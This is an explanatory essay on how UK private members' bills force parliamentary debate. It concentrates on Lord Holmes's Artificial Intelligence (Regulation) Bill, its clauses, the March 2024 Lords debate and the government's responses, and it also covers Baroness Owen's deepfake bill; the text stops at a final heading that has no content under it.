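# Using UK private members' bills to force parliamentary debate on AI regulation

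## How a private member's bill reaches debate, and its odds of becoming law

A private member's bill is a proposal to change the general law of the United Kingdom, brought by an MP or peer who is not a government minister. MPs sit in the elected House of Commons and peers in the unelected House of Lords. Ministers bring nearly all the legislation that passes, because the government controls most of Parliament's time and usually has a majority in the Commons. Few private members' bills become law, but some of the routes for introducing one give the sponsor a debate in which a minister has to state the government's position on the record. Members have used these bills to seek debate on artificial intelligence since November 2023, when the Conservative peer Lord Holmes of Richmond introduced his Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill. The MP Alex Sobel followed in 2026 with a bill to ban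 superintelligence.

Every bill passes through the same stages in each House. First reading is the formal introduction, without debate. Second reading is the debate on general principles. At committee stage, members go through the text clause by clause and can amend it, and they can amend it again at report stage. After third reading the bill goes to the other House, which repeats the sequence, and royal assent then turns it into an Act. A private member's bill has to finish all of this within one parliamentary session, which usually lasts about a year but can run much longer. UK Parliament's *Public bills*, a chapter of the Lords rulebook, allows ministers to carry some government bills over into the next session. A private member's bill falls if it is unfinished at prorogation, the formal end of the session.

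### Two ways in through the Lords

Any peer can introduce a bill without asking permission. Because many want to do so at the start of a session, the Lords holds a ballot two working days after the State Opening. Peers enter a short title and a long title (a statement of what the bill does), but don't need the full text yet. The clerks draw at most 25 bills, and the House gives two of them a first reading each sitting day. After those first readings, any other peer can introduce a bill, first come, first served.

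The Lords ballot decides only the order of first readings. To get a second reading, the sponsor has to agree a date with the Government Whips Office, the party managers who schedule business. According to UK Parliament's guide *Private Members' bills*, these bills are ordinarily allowed one Friday a month, though the Lords rulebook reserves no time for them.

Once the sponsor has a date, the debate is fairly secure. The sponsor opens, other peers speak, a minister responds and the sponsor can reply briefly. Peers seldom vote at this stage, and the Hansard Society's *Private Members' Bills* (2019), a guide from a charity that studies Parliament, notes that peers do not generally talk bills out. If nobody tables an amendment or wants to speak in committee, the sponsor can ask the House to discharge the order of commitment. The bill then goes straight to third reading unless someone objects,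 in which case it must have a committee stage.

A bill that passes the Lords needs an MP to adopt it, and it joins the Commons queue with no priority over the bills already there. Most Lords bills that reach this stage go no further.

### Three ways in through the Commons

The Commons ballot offers the best route to a debate. It normally takes place on the second sitting Thursday of a session, and MPs can enter without a bill or even a subject in mind. In May 2026, 485 MPs competed for the 20 places, according to the campaign group Care Not Killing (2026). The top seven can each claim first place on one of the seven Fridays when second readings have priority, so they are certain of a debate, and by custom a minister speaks in it. MPs lower down the list get a debate only if the one ahead of theirs ends early. The Hansard Society's *Back to Business* (2024) describes "intense lobbying efforts"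 aimed at the winners between the draw and the day they present their bills.

Under the Ten Minute Rule, a backbencher may speak for up to ten minutes to ask leave to introduce a bill. The slot comes after Question Time on a Tuesday or Wednesday, when the chamber and the press gallery are much fuller than on a Friday. One opponent may speak for the same length of time, and MPs vote only if somebody objects. No minister has to reply. If the House gives leave, the bill has its first reading and joins the Friday queue, where it usually gets no further. Many sponsors never have the text printed because they only wanted to make the speech.

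The last route, the presentation bill, secures no debate. An MP gives notice, the clerk reads out the title, and the bill joins the same queue without a speech or a minister's reply. It can keep a subject on the order paper (the House's daily agenda), but it puts no pressure on the government to respond.

### How bills die

The Commons sets aside thirteen Fridays a session for private members' bills. Each sitting runs from 9.30am to 2.30pm, for a total of 65 hours. If that time were divided equally among the 253 bills MPs introduced in the 2022–23 session, each would get about 15 minutes.

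MPs debate the first bill listed until that debate ends, and speeches on these bills have no time limit. An opponent can therefore talk a bill out by speaking until 2.30pm, and even friendly speeches use up the time available. The sponsor of a bill that is talked out must name another day, probably with a worse place in the queue. Supporters can try to force a decision through a closure motion, but according to UK Parliament's *Debating Private Members' Bills in the House of Commons*, at least 100 MPs must vote for it, and they must outnumber those against. That is difficult on a Friday, when most MPs are in their constituencies.

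After 2.30pm the clerk reads out the titles of the bills that the House has not reached. Each can still pass second reading without debate if nobody objects. A single MP, often a government whip, can stop a bill for the day by shouting "object". Proceedings published by Westminster Brief show that on one Friday in the 2024–26 session, MPs blocked bills on abusive lawsuits, ticket sales, horticultural peat and women's state pensions, one after another, without giving an argument against any of them.

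A bill that passes second reading can still stall. If it involves public spending, it needs a money resolution before the committee can consider the spending provisions, and only a minister can move one. Normally only one committee at a time may sit on private members' bills, so a slow bill holds up those behind it.

A private member's bill can also fail because the session ends. The Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) Bill, the MP Kim Leadbeater's proposal to legalise assisted dying, passed the Commons and had far more debating time than most private members' bills get. The Institute for Government, a think tank, records that it ran out of time after 18 months in the two Houses. The bill fell when the session closed on 29 April 2026, the date of the King's closing speech (Parallel Parliament, *Wednesday 29th April 2026*, 2026).

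Outright defeat is much rarer. Only one private member's bill faced a vote at second reading in the 2019–24 parliament, according to the Institute for Government's explainer *Private members' bills*.

### The odds by route

The Hansard Society's *Private Members' Bills (PMBs)* gives figures for each session. Adding them up from 2010–12 to 2023–24 produces the following totals.

| Route | Bills introduced | Became law | Share |
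|---|---|---|---|
| Commons ballot | 220 | 83 | 37.7% |
| Ten Minute Rule | 806 | 5 | 0.6% |
| Presentation | 971 | 17 | 1.8% |
| Lords, by ballot or otherwise | 523 | 5 | 1.0% |
| All routes | 2,520 | 110 | 4.4% |

The Institute for Government also finds 110 successes, from a marginally different total of 2,516 bills.

In 2022–23, the last session in the series that a general election did not cut short, members introduced 296 private members' bills and 24 became law. That 8.1% success rate was the highest in the series. Sixteen of the 24 came from the 20 Commons ballot places. Peers introduced 43 bills, and one passed. In the following session, when Lord Holmes first introduced his AI bill, 5 of 202 bills became law (2.5%), none of them among the 28 from the Lords. By 6 January 2026, the 2024–26 session had produced four Acts from private members' bills introduced in the Commons, according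 to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Private Members' Bills* (2026).

These rates partly reflect government support. Government departments draft some bills themselves and offer them to MPs who do well in the ballot. These "handout bills" have ministerial support, which raises the ballot's success rate, so an MP who uses a high place to oppose government policy should expect a lower chance than 38%. The Institute also found that more than half of the bills that passed second reading and got a committee date in their first House became law. That figure also overstates the chances of a bill that ministers dislike, because such bills tend not to get that far.

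Introducing a bill in the Lords is a poor way for a peer to get an Act passed, but a good way to get a debate in which a minister responds, because the Lords has few of the obstacles that stop most Commons bills before anyone has discussed them.

### When the government takes over the contents

A private member's bill can fail and its contents still become law. On an Institute for Government panel, the journalist Paul Brand spoke of the "campaigning benefit" of bills with little chance of passing. On the same panel, the academic Daniel Gover gave the example of Wera Hobhouse's bill against upskirting, which means taking photographs under someone's clothing without consent. The Conservative MP Sir Christopher Chope objected to the bill on a Friday in June 2018. The government then introduced its own bill, which became the Voyeurism (Offences) Act 2019.

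Baroness Owen of Alderley Edge, a Conservative peer, achieved something similar with a bill on AI-generated sexual images, which she introduced on 6 September 2024. It would have made it an offence to take a sexually explicit image of a person without consent, to create one digitally (a "deepfake"), or to ask someone else to create one. It would also have let courts order the deletion of images.

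Speakers from all the main parties backed her at second reading on 13 December 2024, according to the text of Hansard, the official report of debates, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Non-Consensual Sexually Explicit Images and Videos (Offences) Bill* (2024). The justice minister, Lord Ponsonby of Shulbrede, acknowledged "formidable support" but declined to support the bill. He promised instead that the government would legislate in the current session to meet Labour's manifesto commitment to ban the creation of such deepfakes. When a Labour colleague pressed him on whether he meant the session or the whole parliament, he answered that the words "in this Session" were underlined in his briefing.

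He conceded much less on the details. Baroness Owen wanted an offence based on the absence of consent, so that prosecutors would not have to prove a motive such as causing distress, but he would not commit to that. He also argued that a separate offence of soliciting an image was unnecessary because encouraging or assisting a crime is already a crime. Lord Knight of Weymouth, another Labour peer, asked whether the change could be made through the Data (Use and Access) Bill, a government bill due for debate the following Monday.

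On 22 January 2025, two days after the Lords discharged the order of commitment on Baroness Owen's bill, Lord Ponsonby's deepfake amendment appeared in the House of Lords' *Data (Use and Access) Bill* (2025) papers. Peers thought it too narrow. One amendment in the same papers sought to add soliciting, wherever in the world the person solicited might be. On 28 January, as Parallel Parliament's *Report (2nd Day) (Continued)* (2025) records, the government told the House that it had planned to legislate through a later crime and policing bill but would now use the data bill. It promised fresh amendments at third reading that would take a similar approach to Baroness Owen's "on many key issues".

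The Lords agreed the new offences on 5 February. They covered creating an intimate image of an adult and requesting its creation, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Amendment 2 to Data (Use and Access) Bill* (2025). The Northern Times' *Lords inflict two defeats on Government over new deepfake porn offence* reports that peers also passed two of Baroness Owen's amendments to strengthen the offences against the government's wishes, one by 302 votes to 132. When the two Houses later settled their differences, ministers accepted a duty to review how the "reasonable excuse" defence worked in practice and report to Parliament, according to a Commons debate published by Westminster Brief. The Lords gave final agreement on 11 June 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *House of Lords adopted Data (Use and Access) Bill* (2025), and the bill became the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 that month.

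Her own bill had passed its Lords third reading on 7 February, and UK Parliament's page on the bill (2024) lists no later stage. By then she could say that the government had accepted its content "in a different format", although the new law still did not cover one category of degrading image. Between December and June, ministers made concessions on the timetable, the choice of bill, an offence of requesting an image, and basing the offences on consent.

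The government already meant to ban sexually explicit deepfakes, so the sponsor of the private member's bill cannot have changed its aim. The debate on her bill got a promise with a date from a minister and showed him how many peers would hold him to it. That promise became law through a government bill already before the Lords, to which peers could add the offence and on which they could outvote ministers.

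### The policy that AI bills were written against

Lord Holmes started from a less favourable position, because the government of the day had recently explained why it did not want an AI law. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology set out that view in March 2023 in a white paper, a formal statement of policy, titled *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. It proposed no new regulator and no new legal duties on companies. Existing regulators, such as the Health and Safety Executive and the Competition and Markets Authority, would apply five principles within the fields they already policed:

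1. Safety, security and robustness: AI systems should work reliably, and those responsible should keep identifying and managing the risks.
2. Appropriate transparency and explainability: people should know when and how an organisation uses AI, in as much detail as the risk warrants.
3. Fairness: systems should not undermine legal rights, discriminate unfairly or create unfair market outcomes.
4. Accountability and governance: it should be clear who answers for a system at each point in its life.
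5. Contestability and redress: people should be able to challenge a harmful decision or outcome.

The principles were non-statutory. A regulator could use them to interpret its existing powers, but they gave it no new ones, and nobody could take a company to court solely for breaching a principle.

Ministers held back partly because the technology was changing quickly, and they thought rigid rules written early would soon be out of date. They also worried about burdening businesses, especially small ones, and driving innovation elsewhere. They argued that the risk depends mostly on how a system is used. A chatbot that sorts customer queries for a clothes shop does not need the same rules as a similar system used in medical diagnosis, and the regulator that knows the field is best placed to tell the difference. To keep regulators consistent, the government planned to monitor risks across the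 economy and look for gaps centrally, within its own departments.

In the white paper, the government expected to legislate after an initial voluntary period, when parliamentary time allowed. The law would require regulators to have "due regard" to the principles, but the government reserved the right to drop the idea if the voluntary system worked. Ministers had set no date for the legislation when Lord Holmes introduced his bill that November.

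## Drafting a bill for debate: Lord Holmes's proposed AI Authority

Chris Holmes, Lord Holmes of Richmond, is a former Paralympic swimmer whose work in the Lords concentrates on digital technology. He sat on the select committee on AI that reported in 2018. In 2023 he proposed amendments to a financial services bill, which gave him the idea of requiring every business that uses AI to have an officer responsible for it. In the 2023–24 session he also tried to amend a bill on digital markets to require a review of whether consumer law could cope with AI, though he expected ministers to refuse. He wanted a bill on AI as a whole, and in *UK leadership AI regulation* he dismissed changes of this kind as "tinkering".

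The timing was partly luck, since Holmes came sixth in the Lords ballot, as he told a podcast by the law firm Hogan Lovells. He introduced the bill on 22 November 2023. Earlier that month, the government had hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Holmes thought the summit was right to concentrate on safety, but AI was already affecting people's job applications and university places, often without their knowledge, and he wanted the government to take that just as seriously.

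In *AI 8 Realities, 8 Billion Reasons to Regulate*, Holmes (2025) says he wanted to interest "the public, fellow parliamentarians and the government" in his ideas and in the legislation he thought the country needed. He also hoped the bill would become an Act, although Holmes (2023), in *Artificial intelligence regulation bill*, called the chance "slim". He told Hogan Lovells that each clause was to some extent "stand alone", so that others could reuse the parts on copyright or labelling if the bill as a whole failed.

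Computer Weekly's 2024 interview *Lord Holmes* adds that members often use such bills to "test opinion in Parliament". That phrase is the magazine's, and Holmes spoke of persuading people, so calling his bill a test of support is an interpretation.

### What the nine clauses require

UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* sets out the whole proposal in five pages. Much of it requires the Secretary of State, the cabinet minister responsible, to make regulations, which are secondary legislation that Parliament can accept or reject but not normally amend. Holmes reintroduced the bill in 2025, but his *Parliamentary One Pager AI Bill* (2026) still refers readers to the 2023 text.

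| Clause | What the text itself does | What it leaves to regulations |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI Authority | Obliges ministers to create the body and lists 11 functions | How to set it up; ministers may also change its functions or dissolve it |
| 2. Principles | Obliges the Authority to have regard to 14 principles | Ministers may change the principles |
| 3. Sandboxes | Obliges the Authority to work with regulators on supervised trials of new products | Ministers may change the description of a sandbox |
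| 4. AI officers | Adds AI use, and the officer's name and activities, to company reporting law | The duty on businesses to have an officer, which ministers must impose |
| 5. Training data, labelling and audit | Places no direct duty on businesses | All the duties on developers, suppliers and users, which ministers must impose |
| 6. Public engagement | Obliges the Authority to run a long-term programme and consult on its form | Nothing |
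| 7. Definitions | Defines AI and includes generative AI | Nothing |
| 8. Regulations | Sets the procedure for making them | Any offences, fees, penalties and fines |
| 9. Extent | Applies the Act across the UK from the day it passes | Nothing |

The Authority's functions would include reviewing consumer, privacy and product safety law, monitoring risks across the economy and accrediting independent auditors. Under Clause 1(2)(c), it would also carry out a "gap analysis" to find uses of AI that no regulator properly covers. In *AI Bill regulatory capability*, Holmes based this on legal analysis from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, which had found that many regulators lacked the power to examine algorithms and the data behind them, and that nobody enforced the government's principles in recruitment.

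The bill is vaguer about what happens once the Authority has found a gap. The Authority must "ensure" that "relevant regulators" take account of AI, but it gets no express power to direct them or demand information, and the bill doesn't say which regulators are relevant. In his closing speech in the Lords debate, Holmes (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]*, conceded that the word "relevant" was probably doing "quite heavy lifting". He meant all the economic regulators, and any other regulator whose sector develops or uses AI.

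Clause 2 takes the five principles of the 2023 White Paper and adds nine more. The additions include thorough testing of AI by businesses, AI that is "inclusive by design", and regulatory burdens that are proportionate to their benefits. Only the Authority must have regard to the principles. The bill is weaker on this point than the White Paper, in which ministers had said they might impose a similar duty on the regulators themselves.

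This narrow duty weakens one of Holmes's assurances about Clause 4. According to Hansard, he told peers that the AI officer was a role that need not be one person's whole job in a start-up, and that the proportionality principle would apply. Yet the regulations must cover "any business which develops, deploys or uses AI", with no exemption for small ones. The minister writing them must consult the Authority but has no duty under the bill to follow the principle.

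Under Clause 5, anyone training AI would have to give the Authority a record of all the third-party data and intellectual property they used, and assure it that they had informed consent. Suppliers would have to give customers labels, "health warnings" and a chance to refuse. Businesses would have to let accredited auditors examine their systems. The clause mistakenly lists the duties of suppliers and audited businesses among the things that "any person involved in training AI must" do, which makes the sentence ungrammatical. Peers who sponsor private members' bills have no government drafters to help them, as the House of Lords Delegated Powers and Regulatory Reform Committee's *4th Report of Session 2023–24* (2023) acknowledges.

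Holmes called Clause 6, on public engagement, probably the most important in the bill. He told Hogan Lovells that Baroness Warnock's inquiry into IVF had helped the public accept a frightening new technology, and that he wanted something similar for AI. The clause requires the Authority to engage the public, but nobody has to act on what the public says.

The bill itself creates no offences, but clause 8 would let ministers create them if both Houses approved. Holmes said regulations would have to "go through" the devolved legislatures in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. The text only requires ministers to lay them there first, so those legislatures would have no veto.

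### A job applicant rejected by AI

Holmes asked peers where people should go if an AI shortlisting tool has wrongly rejected them. His 2025 report develops the example with a recent graduate who keeps applying for suitable jobs, gets no interviews and suspects that the software is discriminating. Holmes lists Clauses 1, 2 and 4 as the ones that could help.

A tool that analyses CVs and recommends whom to interview would fall within the bill's definition of AI. Once ministers had made the regulations, the employer would need an AI officer, whose duties would include preventing discriminatory use of the tool and, as far as practicable, keeping its data unbiased. In 2018 Amazon dropped a recruitment tool that had learned from years of mostly male hiring to mark down CVs mentioning "women's" activities. Clause 5, which Holmes leaves off his list, would let an accredited auditor inspect the employer's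 system. The Authority could review whether existing law was adequate and point out that no regulator was responsible for recruitment.

None of this gives the applicant a new remedy. They might not find out that the employer had used AI, because the labelling rule protects "customers", and a job applicant is not obviously a customer of the employer or of the software company. The bill doesn't entitle them to an explanation, an audit or compensation, or set up a complaints procedure. "Contestability and redress" appears in Clause 2 only as a principle for the Authority to consider. Ministers could use Clause 8 to fine employers, but a fine would not compensate the applicant.

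The applicant would still have to bring a discrimination claim under the Equality Act 2010, which Holmes's report describes as the existing route. An audit might supply better evidence, if the applicant could obtain it.

### The most powerful models

The bill has no special rules for the most advanced AI, which was the focus of the Bletchley summit. It sets no threshold of computing power or ability, requires no licence or safety test before release, and gives nobody an express power to halt a model's development. Large language models appear only in the definition of generative AI. A company training one would have to give the Authority the same record of its data as a student training a small model at home.

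The Authority could look at advanced models as part of its work on economy-wide risks and emerging technology. Holmes also wanted it to spot gaps such as the lack of obligations on developers of "foundation models" like GPT-4, though closing that gap would probably take another Act. Sobel's 2026 bill, by contrast, deals directly with the most powerful systems.

### Drafting choices that suited a debate

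A short bill that touches on many subjects gives peers with different interests a reason to speak, and they can read all of it beforehand. The drawback is that ministers would write most of the law. The Delegated Powers Committee called Lord Holmes's bill a "framework bill" and warned the House that ministers could "rewrite significant parts" of it. A government that disliked the Authority could create it and then, if both Houses agreed, remove its functions or dissolve it. Yet ministers would have no power to update the definition of AI, which is probably the part that new technology would make outdated first.

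Using the government's own principles made the bill harder for a minister to attack. Holmes told peers that if the principles were "good enough to be in the White Paper", they were good enough for statute. A minister could still object to the timing or the need for a law, but could hardly object to fairness or accountability. The principles are loose as law, though, because the bill doesn't define "fairness" or "appropriate transparency", and a body that must "have regard" to a principle can consider it and still decide not to follow it.

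Holmes said he had drawn the definition of AI "deliberately broadly" and invited peers to debate it. That kept most uses of AI within the scope of the debate, but it would leave businesses unsure whether the law applied to them. Data Protection Report's *Artificial intelligence regulation bill* (2023) suggests the definition might cover sophisticated office automation that makes no autonomous decisions.

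The main part of the bill's definition of AI matches, word for word, a definition in *The National Security and Investment Act 2021 (Notifiable Acquisition)* (2021), a set of regulations on which company takeovers buyers must report to the government. The bill leaves out limits that those regulations contain. Their *Schedule 3 Artificial intelligence* (2021) defines "cognitive abilities" and covers AI work for only three purposes: identifying or tracking things and people, advanced robotics, and cyber security. Chris Holmes' *Private Members’ Bill to Regulate Artificial Intelligence* calls the bill's definition "broadly aligned" with the one used by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. Technology's Legal Edge, a blog by the law firm DLA Piper, nevertheless treats it as new and as part of a move away from the OECD's wording.

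Holmes kept the proposed Authority small to answer complaints about red tape. He told Computer Weekly that a "huge do-it-all AI regulator" would be expensive and would duplicate the work of others. He assured peers that the Authority's scope would not be much bigger than that of the unit ministers were already planning inside their own department. This invited the obvious objection that the unit made the Authority unnecessary. In the Hogan Lovells interview, Holmes answered that the regulator should be "away from government". The power in Clause 1(3) to dissolve the Authority is hard to reconcile with that aim.

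### The creative industries

Holmes said he had consulted widely while preparing the bill, including with BCS (the professional body for computing), industry and civil society. The best-documented consultation is a meeting in the House of Lords with 25 creative-industry organisations. Holmes says in *AI Bill IP and copyright clause 5* that they covered music, publishing, film and television, news, photography and the visual arts, among other fields.

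They complained that AI developers used creative work without consent or payment, disclosed little about what they had taken, and ignored requests to stop. They also said developers could not remove a work from a model after training on it. They did not oppose AI as such, and some picture libraries were already licensing images to developers.

Clause 5 gave these organisations a stake in a bill that was otherwise mostly about regulators. DACS's *AI [Regulation] Bill debated in House of Lords* confirms that the artists' rights body was invited to comment before second reading. In the debate Lord Freyberg, a crossbench peer, cited DACS's report on a survey of 1,000 artists and their representatives. UK Music (2024), which represents the music industry, welcomed peers' support for its principles of creators' choice, labelling and record keeping. Both organisations' statements focus on copyright,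 so they are weak evidence of support for an AI Authority.

Their comments did not change the bill before the debate. UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* (2023) still lists the text of 22 November 2023 as the current version. But the consultation could give peers arguments and examples.

The bill also offered creators less than Holmes described in his speech. He told peers that creators wanted to take part in AI in a "consented, negotiated, paid-for manner", but no clause mentions payment. Clause 5 would require developers to comply with copyright law, but the organisations said that law already prohibited what developers were doing. The clause would also let ministers treat consent as "implied (opt-out)", so that developers could use a work unless its owner objected. When a later government proposed an opt-out system, Holmes's 2025 report set out creators' objections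 that opting out would take a lot of time and might be technically impossible.

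## Securing a debate and reading the support: the Lords in 2024

The Lords debated Lord Holmes's bill at second reading on Friday 22 March 2024, four months after he introduced it. The debate lasted about two hours and twenty minutes. He had prepared for it by holding a meeting to explain the bill to other peers.

The government waited until the debate to give its view on the bill. On the morning of the debate, *Bid to create AI Authority amid pleas for swifter action* (Wheeler, 2024) quoted a spokesman who said ministers would confirm their position in the chamber, as usual. Their general policy was already public, but a minister now had to apply it to a specific text and answer questions about it.

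### Who spoke, and for what

Twenty peers spoke. UK Parliament lists 21 who had signed up, but Baroness Anelay of St Johns did not speak, and Baroness Twycross stood in for her Labour colleague Lord Leong. Parallel Parliament's *All 4 Parliamentary debates in the Lords on 22nd Mar 2024* (2024) gives each speaker's name and party. The table sorts sixteen of the speakers by what they said, leaving out Lord Holmes, the Liberal Democrat and Labour front benches, and the minister. Crossbenchers are peers who belong to no party.

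| Position | Conservative | Crossbench | Labour | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| For the bill | Fairfax, Kirkhope, Moyo | Finlay, Freyberg, Kidron, Thomas | Chandos, Davies | Empey (Ulster Unionist), Bishop of Worcester | 11 |
| For some legislation, doubtful or undecided about this bill | Young | Erroll | – | – | 2 |
| Against an AI Authority, or doubtful of one | Ranger, Stowell, Vaizey | – | – | – | 3 |
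| Total | 7 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 16 |

Some of these placings are debatable. Only four of the eleven speakers in the top row (Viscount Chandos, Lord Thomas, Lord Kirkhope and Baroness Moyo) used the word "support" about the bill itself. The Bishop of Worcester supported its "ambitions". Baroness Finlay never explicitly endorsed the bill, but she wanted a light-touch regulator working across many fields. Lord Empey hoped the government would take the bill over and refine it. Baroness Moyo backed it after criticising it for most of her speech. She is listed as non-affiliated in the speakers' list but as a Conservative in the transcript.

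Eight of the nine speakers from outside the Conservative party supported the bill. Of the seven Conservatives, three supported it, three opposed it and one took a position in between. The Conservatives' speeches are probably more informative, because opposition peers lose nothing by criticising a government's inaction, while Lord Fairfax and Lord Kirkhope were disagreeing with their own ministers.

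### What they disagreed about

Lord Thomas of Cwmgiedd, a former Lord Chief Justice, made the broadest case for legislation. He wanted the same standards in every market, because nineteenth-century courts had sometimes made the mistake of setting separate rules for each one. He also wanted simple rules. He argued that innovators dreaded regulation because Parliament had given them the wrong kind, and that another regulator with a "vast empire" would drive them away. He preferred self-regulation under an independent regulator.

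Lord Thomas said the "fundamental flaw" in the government's policy was that it left the current regulatory system in place. Lord Holmes's bill also leaves that system in place, but adds a small body to review it as a whole.

Lord Vaizey of Didcot, a former digital economy minister, drew the opposite lesson from history. He said the internet's technical standards had long been self-regulated, so AI could develop largely the same way, and this was not necessarily the time for an AI safety regulator. He thought the government's approach was right, but complained that nobody could tell which AI body was responsible for what. He thought ministers could fix that without an Act.

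Lord Young of Cookham, a former cabinet minister, had the same complaint about regulators. He had searched the White Paper and the government's later response for a list of all the regulators and what they covered, but found none. In education alone he counted a government department, two regulators for schools and exams, and another for universities, and could not tell which was looking at AI that marks homework or tutors children at home. He called the bill a "heroic first shot" and asked that Clause 1(2)(c), the gap analysis, survive even if the rest did not. This was the easiest request for a government to meet, since a department could do the analysis without a new body.

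Peers also disagreed about whether one body could do the job. Lord Empey thought adding AI to the duties of existing regulators would spread scarce experts too thinly and give "dilute and feeble" results. Lord Ranger of Northwood had the same worry about the AI Authority, which would have to oversee other regulators, monitor risks across the economy and encourage innovation all at once. He expected Britain would eventually need a public body to give guidance on AI, but did not believe a single authority could control the technology. He also objected to the "health warnings" in Clause 5, which he thought would damage trust between government and industry.

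Baroness Stowell of Beeston, who chaired the Lords Communications and Digital Committee, told Lord Holmes that she could not support his bill because she disagreed with the idea of an AI Authority. She was open to some legislation, and wanted safety tests for the riskiest models, stronger existing regulators and an update to copyright law, which she considered "a clear case for government action now". She feared that extensive rules would protect the largest companies from competition.

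She warned of regulatory capture, where an industry gains control over its regulators. Lord Fairfax of Cameron used the same idea to argue for a regulator. The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had warned of extinction before the Bletchley summit and then declined to legislate, and Fairfax repeated a suspicion that Sunak had himself been captured.

Lord Fairfax gave most of his speech to catastrophic risk. He quoted a statement that Chinese and Western scientists had issued in Beijing the week before, which called for governments to register models and training runs above certain thresholds. He wanted a single, expert and "very well-funded" regulator. Lord Holmes's bill provides for neither registration nor such a regulator, and its Authority is deliberately small. Baroness Stowell thought that "existential sci-fi scenarios" had already narrowed the government's view of AI safety too much.

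Baroness Moyo, an economist, feared that officials would treat innovation as secondary, even though the bill lists supporting it among the Authority's functions, and that avoiding risk would become the organisation's habit. Viscount Chandos had already partly answered this concern by citing a representative of the drug company Merck, who had told a Lords committee that the life sciences do well in countries with strong regulation. In his closing speech Lord Holmes agreed that heavy-handed rules would stifle innovation, but said that regulation of the right size encourages it. Neither man showed that the bill's regulation was the right size, and the Merck evidence concerns a different industry.

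Baroness Kidron, a crossbencher who campaigns for children's safety online, called herself "a fan of the Bill" and wanted to add children's rights and employment rights to its principles. As a fallback, she asked whether the government would consider putting the Bill's contents into the data bill then going through Parliament if there was to be no AI bill, but Viscount Camrose did not answer her. Ministers wanted the data bill to pass, so they could not simply have let it run out of time.

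### The opposition front benches

Lord Clement-Jones, for the Liberal Democrats, wished the bill "very well" and called it "a really good start". But he ultimately wanted broader regulation, with rules graded by risk across every sector, specific rules for fields such as finance, and internationally agreed standards for testing and audit.

Baroness Twycross used much of the speech Lord Leong had prepared. She said a Labour government would act without delay and require safety reports from companies developing the most advanced AI. Labour would "support and welcome the principles" of the bill while staying "open-minded on the current situation and solution". She did not commit the party to an AI Authority, but described a new regulatory innovation office that would set and monitor targets for how quickly regulators approved products.

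### What the minister refused and conceded

Viscount Camrose, a junior minister at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, spoke for eleven minutes. He expressed "reservations" about the bill and turned down its main proposals one by one, according to Hansard:

- **AI Authority:** a central team inside his department, without a basis in statute, was the right mechanism "at present".
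- **AI officers:** it was too soon to require them even for the most capable systems, and for most uses of AI they could quickly become a disproportionate burden.
- **Labelling:** nobody had yet proved a technology that would work at scale, so the law should not demand it.

He also repeated the White Paper's general argument against legislating too early.

The minister based nearly all his refusals on timing, and he made several concessions. He expected to have to place a statutory duty on regulators to have due regard to the White Paper's principles, after a voluntary period. He accepted that there might one day be a case for moving the central team out of government. He promised to review gaps in regulators' powers, which partly met what Lord Young wanted. He also said that developers of the most capable systems might need "additional binding measures", and that every country would eventually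 have to legislate once it understood the risks of those systems.

Little of this was new. The White Paper had already suggested the duty on regulators. The line about every country legislating came from a document the government published in February, and Lord Young had quoted it earlier in the debate. The minister gave no date for any legislation. He was most open to binding rules for the most powerful models, for which Lord Holmes's bill has no special provisions.

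In his closing speech, Lord Holmes asked the minister for the list of regulators and restated the case for acting now. He borrowed a Yorkshire saying to sum up the government's policy as "see all, hear all, do nowt". He did not answer Baroness Stowell's or Lord Ranger's objections to the Authority. The House then gave the bill its second reading without a vote.

The minister had also given several undertakings with rough dates, and peers could check progress on them at the bill's third reading seven weeks later.

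| What Viscount Camrose said on 22 March | What he reported on 10 May |
|---|---|
| Key regulators would publish their AI plans by 30 April | They had done so, and the government had put them on one web page |
| An advice service for innovators, run by four regulators, would open in mid-May | It had opened on 22 April, with up to £2 million of funding |
| A steering committee to coordinate regulators would follow in the coming months | Officials were still designing it, with an update due in the summer |
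| The government would shortly consult on a register of AI risks | No mention of the register |
| An update on AI and copyright would come soon | No mention |

The debate gave Lord Holmes a public record of ministers' promises and a second occasion to compare them with the government's actions. It did not cause what ministers delivered, because the government had written to the regulators in February and had already funded the advice service.

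### Through the Lords without an amendment to the policy

On 24 April Lord Holmes told the House that nobody had tabled an amendment or asked to speak in committee. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* (2024) records that peers agreed to his motion to discharge the order of commitment, so they did not examine the bill clause by clause. The only change at third reading was a "privilege amendment", standard wording that acknowledges the Commons' control over taxation and public spending.

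Peers had told Lord Holmes at second reading what they wanted to change, so the absence of amendments did not mean they agreed on the text. Baroness Kidron wanted to add to Clause 2, Lord Ranger wanted the health warnings removed, and Lord Freyberg said that artists would have welcomed a clause on payment. Viscount Chandos had looked forward to discussing the details later. Nobody tabled an amendment on any of these points or on the Delegated Powers Committee's warning about ministers' powers, and Baroness Stowell, who opposed the central proposal, did not insist on a committee stage.

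Peers probably saw little point in improving a bill they expected to fail. Amendments would also have taken time, which gave the bill's supporters a reason not to propose any, and its opponents could rely on the Commons to stop it.

UK Parliament's *Lords private members' bills in the 2023-24 session* (2024) shows that two more bills also skipped committee because they had no amendments, and passed third reading on 10 May. One was a Labour peer's bill to protect workers from being dismissed and rehired on worse terms, a subject on which the parties were unlikely to agree about every detail.

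At third reading, Lord Holmes described the voice of the House in March as "positive, almost unified". Lord Leong was more cautious, seeing a consensus that some kind of AI regulation was needed but saying that its "purpose, form and extent" would require further debate. Those three questions cover nearly everything a bill has to settle. He said that Labour would "urgently introduce binding regulation", repeated the party's support for the principles behind the bill and wished the bill well in the Commons.

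Viscount Camrose was firmer than in March, when he had expressed reservations. He now said that the government did "not support the Bill", although it was not ruling out a future law. Lord Empey replied that if there was to be no legislative framework, "we need to know that", and complained that Britain was losing the lead it had taken at Bletchley. According to Parallel Parliament, the minister denied any loss of momentum. He said it was better to wait and legislate for specific risks than to pass "blanket legislation".

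### No first reading in the Commons

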